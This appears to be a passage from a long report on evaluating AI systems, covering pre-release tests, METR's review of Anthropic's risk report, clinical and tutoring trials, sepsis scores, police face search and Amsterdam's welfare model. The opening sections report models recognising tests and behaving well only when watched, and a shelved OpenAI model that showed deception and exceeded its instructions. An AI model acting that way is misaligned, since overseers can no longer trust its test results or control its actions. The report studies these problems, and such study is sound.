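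If a model recognises 80 per cent of the trials as tests and always behaves well in them, only 200 of the 1,000 trials provide evidence about real use. The upper bound then rises from 3 in 1,000 to about 15 in 1,000, and the number of weekly failures it allows among 800 million users rises to 12 million. If the model recognises every trial, a result with no failures sets no bound, and running another 100,000 trials of the same kind would not help.

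A model that recognises a test may do exactly what it would have done anyway, so recognition isn't proof of bad behaviour. But the tester would see the same clean result if the model had behaved well only because it noticed the test. Developers can compare the trials in which a model shows signs of recognising the test with those in which it doesn't, and similar results would be somewhat reassuring. However, a model may recognise a test without showing it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed among the limitations of its case in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

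Alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended, raise a related worry. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on these tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. The problem resembles the contamination of coding benchmarks, except that a model can learn the style of an alignment test without having seen the questions.

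### Tests built from real usage

Developers can build tests from real conversations. A developer takes conversations from users who have agreed to this use of their data, removes names and other identifying details, and cuts each one off just before the old model's reply. The candidate model writes a new reply, which people or another model grade. Because the prompts come from real use, they give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. The mix of subjects also matches what people ask about, if the users who agreed are typical of the rest.

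OpenAI could have tested its April 2025 update this way by replaying several thousand requests for personal advice on the old and new versions and counting how often each endorsed a bad plan. It would still have had to think of measuring sycophancy.

The method has other weaknesses. It is still an offline evaluation, so it doesn't show what the user would have said next, and it misses harm that builds up over many conversations. Old conversations also don't include the new uses people find for a more capable model. Models that act on a user's behalf are harder to test this way because the developer has to build imitation websites and email accounts for them to work in, and the model may recognize from the imitations that it is being tested. The conversations are also private, and removing a name does little to protect someone who has described a rare illness and a small town. Regulators cannot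 repeat the test without access to the conversations.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

Pre-release tests sometimes stop a release. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It had also been willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

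OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably expensive. The company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Exceeding instructions also does the most damage in such tasks, since no person is there to notice. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

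This case is fairly strong evidence that a developer's tests can find a serious fault in a very capable model, and that the developer will sometimes accept a loss because of the results. As with benchmarks, the bad result deserves more weight than a good one would, because a model that recognised the test would be more likely to hide deception than to display it. But the case doesn't show what the same tests missed in the models that OpenAI did release. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and a company facing stronger competition could set a lower standard.

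A bad model can now do harm before release, because developers' own staff use new models before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, therefore describes a process that starts earlier than the 2025 one. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. It tests alignment and monitors behaviour while staff use a model internally, and adds protections against misuse when it releases the model to the public.

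### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders can check a developer's reasoning as well as its models. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues at length that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. Roughly, Anthropic argues that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that the misalignment it knows about carries little expected harm. It considers severe undetected misalignment very unlikely and expects its safeguards to deal with much of the remaining risk. Its confidence about undetected misalignment rests partly on an alignment assessment, so models' ability to recognize tests weakens that part of the argument.

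*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary for security specialists, reports that Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. It then revised one of its ratings for chemical and biological risks.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), thought the risk was probably low but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld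 from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These two judgements are compatible. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. That reason for reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and they are improving quickly. A regulator who hears that a model poses little risk should therefore ask whether the model is incapable of serious harm or whether the developer has good evidence that it would not cause serious harm even if it could.

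Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, which a regulator would not normally allow a company under review to do. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

Reviewers have since got deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the misalignment review, announced that a METR team was starting to receive access like an employee's. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used extensive private data to examine a different danger, AI systems speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible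 that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The blogger's summary notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for this danger had become saturated, which left the company with less evidence than before.

People disagree about whether such reviewers are independent enough. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which is sensible, but the company still chooses which evaluators get access. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. The scientific problem may be harder to fix, since even an auditor with full access and no ties to the company would have to decide what to measure. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies seldom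 make claims about this risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

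## Randomised trials with patients, clinicians and pupils

A randomised trial can show whether people make better decisions with a health chatbot than without it, which a developer may not learn from months of other testing. The trial measures the person and the system together, so its result reflects badly worded questions and good advice that users ignore. It also compares the chatbot with an alternative, which benchmarks don't do. For example, a chatbot that leads 80 per cent of patients to the right decision would be better than a web search that leads half of them to it, but worse than a telephone line staffed by nurses that leads 90 per cent to it.

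Few researchers run such trials. Rudzicz (2026), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI*, cites a count of 4,609 peer-reviewed papers on language models in clinical medicine from January 2022 to September 2025, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials. Some trials measure only what doctors write down, which may not tell us much about their patients.

### Invented cases

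Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also ran a trial in which 1,298 members of the public had to name the likely condition in scenarios written by doctors and decide what kind of care to seek. They were randomly assigned to have help from one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all since superseded) or none. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that the models named the right condition in 94.9 per cent of scenarios when given the full description directly. People using the models named it in less than 34.5 per cent, no better than people without them.

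Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) break down the 61-point loss in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*. Accuracy fell from 95 to 83 per cent when the models got a single message in a participant's own words, and to 64 per cent over a whole conversation. A better benchmark could include both conditions. The last 30 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's decision, which no test of the model alone would have detected. Raman and colleagues warn that the split may be different elsewhere.

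Doctors have also struggled to benefit from a good model. In 2024 Goh and other researchers gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose and randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4 alongside their usual references. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that the doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and the others 74, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent with prompts the researchers had written. The same group's 2025 trial tested 92 physicians on choosing treatment and follow-up. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher, which suggests that doctors can benefit from such help despite the 2024 result.

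OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4, and many doctors now use AI anyway, which changes what a trial should compare. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark paper, now includes a trial from April 2026 that accounts for this. Each of 101 physicians handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked, including commercial AI products. Because each doctor worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between doctors don't distort the comparison. The third condition is the closest to what doctors would do today if their hospital bought no AI product.

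All these trials used random assignment, and none of them measured anyone's health. They show whether people reach better answers on paper.

### Real patients in Kenya and Nigeria

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. A green light means no concern, and a yellow light comes with advice. With a red light, the clinician must read a warning before continuing but still decides what to do.

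In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits across the two groups. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, or about one treatment error avoided in every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, helped to write it and chose the raters.

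A larger effort to measure patients' health followed almost at once. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. An expert panel judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group.

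After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment changed the direction of the result because the trial randomised clinicians rather than patients. At one clinic, for example, the control group's clinicians saw 585 patients and the AI group's saw 90. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

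Reviewers who read the notes from 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. Care may have improved, though most of these patients would have recovered either way. Alternatively, the tool may have prompted clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, and the reviewers, who saw only the notes, may have mistaken fuller notes for better care.

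Evidence from Nigeria supports the second explanation. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had health workers at two clinics write a plan for each patient, then optionally revise it after feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised plans. Physicians at the clinics, who examined the same patients without knowing which plan was which, saw little or no improvement. This shows that reviewers who see only the notes can be too generous. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to different care, so the study can't show how the tool affected their health. Ratings by language models may be even more generous than those by physicians. In Penda's first study, GPT-4.1 found 22 per cent fewer treatment errors with AI assistance, while physicians found 13 per cent fewer.

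Clinicians also have to act on the advice. In the first month of Penda's rollout, clinicians with the tool left nearly as many red warnings unresolved as colleagues who couldn't see the warnings. Managers then coached them and showed them how they ranked against peers, and they left fewer unresolved. In the later trial, which had no such incentives, experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92 per cent of the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed it in only 20 per cent of cases. A hospital that buys the same software without the coaching may benefit much less.

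### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial is the best evidence here that AI can improve medical care. Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI-supported screening, a program called Transpara decided whether each scan needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening in 2021 and 2022.

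According to Sánchez, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and had 44 per cent fewer scans to read. Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which screening misses and which are discovered before the next round or within about two years. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

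The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI narrowly met that standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported this as a 12 per cent reduction, which is the best single estimate, but the interval also includes an increase of up to 18 per cent.

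With about 53,000 women in each group, AI led to roughly 74 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have become apparent in the next two years. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so its results don't show whether finding these cancers early saves lives or leads to needless treatment. It is much more certain that AI saves radiologists time.

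Colonoscopy trials have a similar limit. In one trial of 685 patients, published in 2020, doctors using a program named GI Genius found growths called adenomas in 54.8 per cent of patients, compared with 40.4 per cent without it. US regulators have since authorised GI Genius, but the trial did not measure whether fewer people got cancer.

### Tutors in schools and universities

AI tutors have produced gains in some trials and losses in others. Google ran a trial in Sierra Leone with Fab AI and published it as *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested the Khan Academy learning site with an AI tutor in Tennessee. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same course at a US university. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) is a useful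 contrast with Liu and colleagues' study. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread.

| Trial | Setting | Use of the AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Teaching with Gemini* | 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone | In lessons planned and led by teachers | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Pupils seldom used the tutor | Small gains, much as without the tutor |
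| Liu and colleagues | 30 instructors at a US university | Students had access to a tutor | −0.37 |
| *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* | Classes at 19 universities | In ways that instructors designed | +0.32 |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 moves a student from the middle down to about the 36th.

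Low use probably explains much of the Tennessee result. Researchers usually count pupils in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the tutor. If a tutor raises its users' scores by 0.25 but only one pupil in five uses it, the average gain across the group is 0.05. In Sierra Leone, teachers set aside lesson time, and classes used Gemini for about 15 hours over eight weeks, more than the 12 Google had asked for.

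The alternative was also weaker in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. Control classes continued with ordinary lessons, while the others got tablets or computers, worked in pairs and followed a set lesson structure. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so training doesn't explain the gain, but the gain can be attributed only to the whole package, not to the chatbot alone.

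The negative result is harder to explain. The choice of outcome seems an unlikely reason for the fall. Final grades usually include coursework and can reflect how an instructor marks, while the 19-university trial relied on uncurved scores, typically from supervised pen-and-paper exams. But help from AI would, if anything, tend to raise coursework marks. A more plausible reason is that students who can turn to a tutor whenever they like let it do some of the thinking, whereas a teacher can plan a lesson so that they have to do it themselves. In Sierra Leone, only 2.1 per cent of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution.

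Supervision isn't the only factor either. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students to a textbook alone, an AI tutor they could use only after reading by themselves, or an AI tutor they could use without restriction. AI tutoring improved learning without reducing how much students read. The students were preparing for an exam with rewards for doing well, which may have given them a reason to use the tutor properly.

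*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a British trial with 165 pupils, had the closest supervision of these trials. Human tutors checked every message from Google's model and could rewrite it. Pupils taught this way solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, against 60.7 per cent for pupils with human tutors alone. This is encouraging evidence for using the model to assist tutors, but it does not show what would happen if a school removed the tutors.

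The number of pupils in these trials can overstate how much information they provide, because pupils in one class share a teacher and their scores are not independent. If each class has m pupils and a share r of the variation in scores lies between classes, n pupils provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. Google's trial enrolled 1,763 pupils in classes of about 37. If r were 0.2, they would provide about as much information as 215 independent pupils. This helps to explain why the confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, or from almost nothing to a very large gain. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, also lists only 1,423 pupils with results from both the first and the last test.

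Stronger pupils gained the most. Google's estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average, but only 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below it. The pupils who most needed help therefore gained much less than the average suggests. Google acknowledges this and suspects that low motivation and weak reading or computer skills hold these pupils back.

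### Whether a benchmark can show that a system is ready

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI* that hospitals should use benchmarks only to pick candidate systems, and should base the case for deployment on other evidence, such as studies that follow the system in use. Their paper, presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, points out that many models with top scores have failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have brought clinical benefits.

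A program with a modest test score can still help a clinician. Suppose a radiologist finds 75 of 100 cancers and a program alone finds 60, including ten that the radiologist missed. If the radiologist accepts those ten without dropping any others, the two together find 85. A second program that finds the same 75 cancers as the radiologist would add nothing, yet a benchmark that scores each program separately would rank it above the first.

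The advice to take a bad score more seriously than a good one applies less strongly when an expert checks the program's output. A radiologist, for example, can dismiss false alarms and catch cancers the program misses. Someone using a chatbot alone often can't tell which answers to dismiss, so a bad score should still count heavily for a product sold directly to patients.

The trials support Zhang and colleagues on the main point. Models that named the right condition 95 per cent of the time did not help the people who used them. But an earlier version of *Position* went further, claiming that benchmarks "often tell us very little about deployment readiness". That is too pessimistic about benchmarks that could still be built. Raman and colleagues estimate that tests with patients' own words and whole conversations would have revealed about half the gap in Bean's trial.

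### Models that change before the results appear

The obvious objection to trials is that they are too slow. MASAI enrolled its last women in December 2022 and published its main result in January 2026. The later Penda trial tested GPT-4o in the spring and summer of 2025, and by the time its paper was accepted in June 2026, much stronger models were available. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". A regulator that insists on a trial of every version might approve only obsolete software, and patients would go without improvements in the meantime.

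Some of the delay is avoidable. Google's Sierra Leone trial ended in December 2025 and its results came out in May. When a new version of Gemini arrived after six weeks, classes switched to it for the last three weeks, as they would have done outside a trial. The result therefore applies to a way of teaching with whichever model is current, but if the new version had been worse, the average across both versions could have hidden it.

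Some outcomes also take a long time to measure. Interval cancers take up to two years to appear, however quickly the software improves. Serious harm is rare in primary care, and Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions. Researchers can get faster answers by rating notes instead, but in Kenya and Nigeria the ratings improved without a clear improvement for patients.

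A cheaper option is to test more before a trial and monitor more after release. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them Google employees, propose combining benchmarks, automated graders and expert review during development, then monitoring the product in use. This would suit a company that updates its models often. Even they consider static benchmarks insufficient for validating real-world performance. They would also like monitoring to cover patients' health, but this is difficult because separate organisations hold the data. Raman and colleagues suggest starting with cheap checks, such as comparing patients' questions with those in the benchmark, and keeping trials for what depends on human decisions.

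Trial results also keep some of their value after the model is replaced. Penda built AI Consult so that it could swap in a new model, but warnings were ignored and advice was badly timed largely because of the clinic's routine. A stronger model may ask better questions and make fewer mistakes, and a developer can check for mistakes in days by rerunning stored cases. But an older trial can still be the best evidence on whether a tired clinician reads the warning. The case for a new trial is strongest when people's role in the system changes, for example when a clinic lets the AI prescribe without a clinician's approval.

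## Pilots and outside checks on live cases

A hospital or welfare office that can't run a randomised trial can still pilot a system on a limited number of its own cases before deciding whether to keep it. In an outside validation, researchers independent of the developer compare the system's scores with what happened to the people it scored. Both are good ways to check whether the system's outputs were right, but they provide little evidence about whether it improved anyone's health or income.

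A system that passed its tests can fail on live cases because the people differ from those in the test data, because staff can't practically use the output, or because the cut-off for action is too high or too low. It matters which of these happened, because retraining the model won't help if staff can't use it over a clinic's slow internet.

### Dataset shift and the Epic sepsis score

Epic released its sepsis score in 2018. The program scores each patient from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a cut-off. Epic's information sheet reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

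In 2021 a team at Michigan's university hospital checked the score against nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The score triggered alerts for 18 per cent of patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. Doctors seldom learned anything new from the score, since it picked out only 183 patients, 7 per cent of those with sepsis, who had not received antibiotics in time.

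Much of the fall to 0.63, which looks like dataset shift, came from a disagreement about how to define sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The model had therefore partly learned to predict that a doctor was about to treat sepsis, which is a failure of construct validity. Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

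Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) later provided better evidence of dataset shift in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They ran the original model at four US health systems, using the same definition of sepsis at each, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The difference must therefore have come from the patients and the way each hospital treats and records them. Large referral centres have sicker patients who often develop sepsis days after admission, and those cases are harder to predict than infections that patients already have when they arrive.

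Epic had replaced the model by then. Version 2, released in November 2022, uses a newer clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients. All four health systems had retrained it before Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits.

| Health system | AUC | Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
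| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 2 beat the original at every site, so the outside criticism was probably worthwhile. But the cut-offs differ so much between sites that a hospital which copied Emory's cut-off of 37 could miss far more cases than it expected. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within 12 hours. The AUCs also leave out patients who became septic in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

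Many hospitals have been slow to switch. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### Workflow in Thai eye clinics

Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes, which can damage the retina and cause blindness. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who usually took at least a week or two to reply. A Google program could read a photograph in minutes with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched and interviewed nurses who used it in 11 clinics.

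The program rejected photographs too poor to read safely. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and *MIT Technology Review* reported that the program rejected more than a fifth of the images. Clinics told those patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which meant more time off work and, for people without a car, a difficult journey. Some nurses believed the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes, and others lost time retaking or editing them. The clinics also had to upload every image, and a slow connection limited one nurse to ten patients in two hours.

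An earlier test, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), could not have revealed this problem because all 25,326 images it used from the Thai screening programme were gradable. As with the first-hour sepsis patients, the accuracy figure covered only people for whom the system could give an answer.

The poor photographs were a form of dataset shift, but the program handled them cautiously by giving no result instead of a wrong one. The burden on patients came from how the clinic handled rejected images. If a specialist had been able to look at them the same day, the same rejection rate would have caused much less trouble.

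Google's program was accurate in use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020 and found that the program was right about sight-threatening disease 94.7 per cent of the time. Clinics referred 31.5 per cent of the patients, including those with unreadable images or poor vision. A regulator who saw only the accuracy figure would have thought the introduction had gone smoothly. Beede and colleagues make a good case for sending observers before and during an accuracy study, when lighting and referral rules are also easiest to change.

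### Thresholds in British police searches

A face-search program scores how similar a photograph is to each stored face and returns the faces that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold removes wrong matches but also some correct ones. British police search a database of more than 19 million custody photographs this way, about 25,000 times a month according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

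The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the program for the Home Office (the interior ministry), which published the results in December 2025. The rates below measure how often the program returns a match for someone who isn't in the database it searches. They are for one of the lower threshold settings and come from a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures.

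| Person in the photograph | False positive rate | Per 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year. Documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that the chiefs learned of it in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council would not tell the reporters what threshold was now in use.

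At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have meant about 10,500 fewer searches with a lead for the police. The reported figures don't show how many of those leads pointed to the right person, so outsiders can't judge whether the forces had a good argument. They may have had one, because a 2021 update to the program produced seven times as many correct matches in Home Office tests, and a threshold strict enough to remove the bias could have undone much of that gain.

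The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose ignoring a correct match does harm M, pursuing an incorrect one does harm W, and a match has probability p of being correct. Pursuing it is worthwhile if pM is greater than (1 − p)W, or equivalently if p is greater than W/(M + W). If ignoring a correct match is nine times as harmful as pursuing an incorrect one, officers should follow up any match with more than a 10 per cent chance of being correct. If the harms are equal, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent.

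W is small when a match leads only to discreet enquiries and large when it leads to an arrest. The case for a low threshold therefore relies on officers checking each match. In its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the Home Office wrote that the police were confident their training and procedures protected the public from the bias. It also asked the police inspectorate to look into the matter.

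The inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*, some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. Some made too few further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the result. Others searched with blurred photographs or pictures of several faces. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police questioned after a wrong match.

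The data protection regulator, the ICO, could not have pressed for a safer setting because it did not know about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner said the office had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police, by contrast, paused its use of live facial recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, after finding possible accuracy and bias risks.

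### Smart Check in Amsterdam

In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a program to select welfare applications for investigation, a job then done by caseworkers. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them, and it did almost everything that critics of such systems recommend. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project in detail, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures by group. Reporters could not see applicants' data, so they sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, so small differences in the figures deserve little weight.

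The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, past benefits and the number of registered addresses. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each fact added to the score. If an applicant scored above 0.56, the case went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the person's home. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity.

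They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, then tried it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff rechecked the flagged cases with no consequences for the applicants. Although nationality had been left out of the model, it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

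Whether that counts as unfair depends on the measure, as Lighthouse's figures for the original model show.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the third measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

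It could not have equalised all four. The last measure equals t × d/(1 − d) × b/(1 − b), where t is the share of applications worth investigating that the model catches, d is the share of flags that are wrong, and b is the share of all applications that are worth investigating. Calculated from the table, b is 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others. Even if t and d were the same for both groups, the model would therefore flag non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate about 1.7 times as often as their Dutch counterparts. Both values of b come from the judgement of city staff, who may not have treated the groups alike.

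The city then reweighted the training data, making past cases of non-Western applicants count for less if they had been worth investigating and for more if they had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. On the old applications, this almost removed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, grew.

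A live pilot followed in 2023, with nearly 1,600 applications and real investigations. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

The extra investigations are the easiest part to explain. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. Suppose a model catches 60 per cent of problem applications and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 applications had problems, it would correctly flag 300 and wrongly flag 50. If only 70 had problems, it would correctly flag 42 and wrongly flag 93. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the city had probably set the cut-off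 too low and could easily have raised it, but found no simple explanation for the reversed bias.

Some of that reversal may have been due to chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men, a rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean 146 women wrongly flagged, compared with 120 men. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in rates runs from just below zero to about 7 percentage points. The true rates may have been different, but a pilot of this size could not have established whether they were for small groups such as migrant mothers.

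The comparison with caseworkers is also less reliable than it sounds, because accounts of it conflict. The Pulitzer Center describes people reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the usual screening. If Lighthouse is right, the city was comparing the model with caseworkers' earlier record on other applications.

In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. Its manager wanted another 12 months to improve the model.

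### Whether Smart Check was a failure

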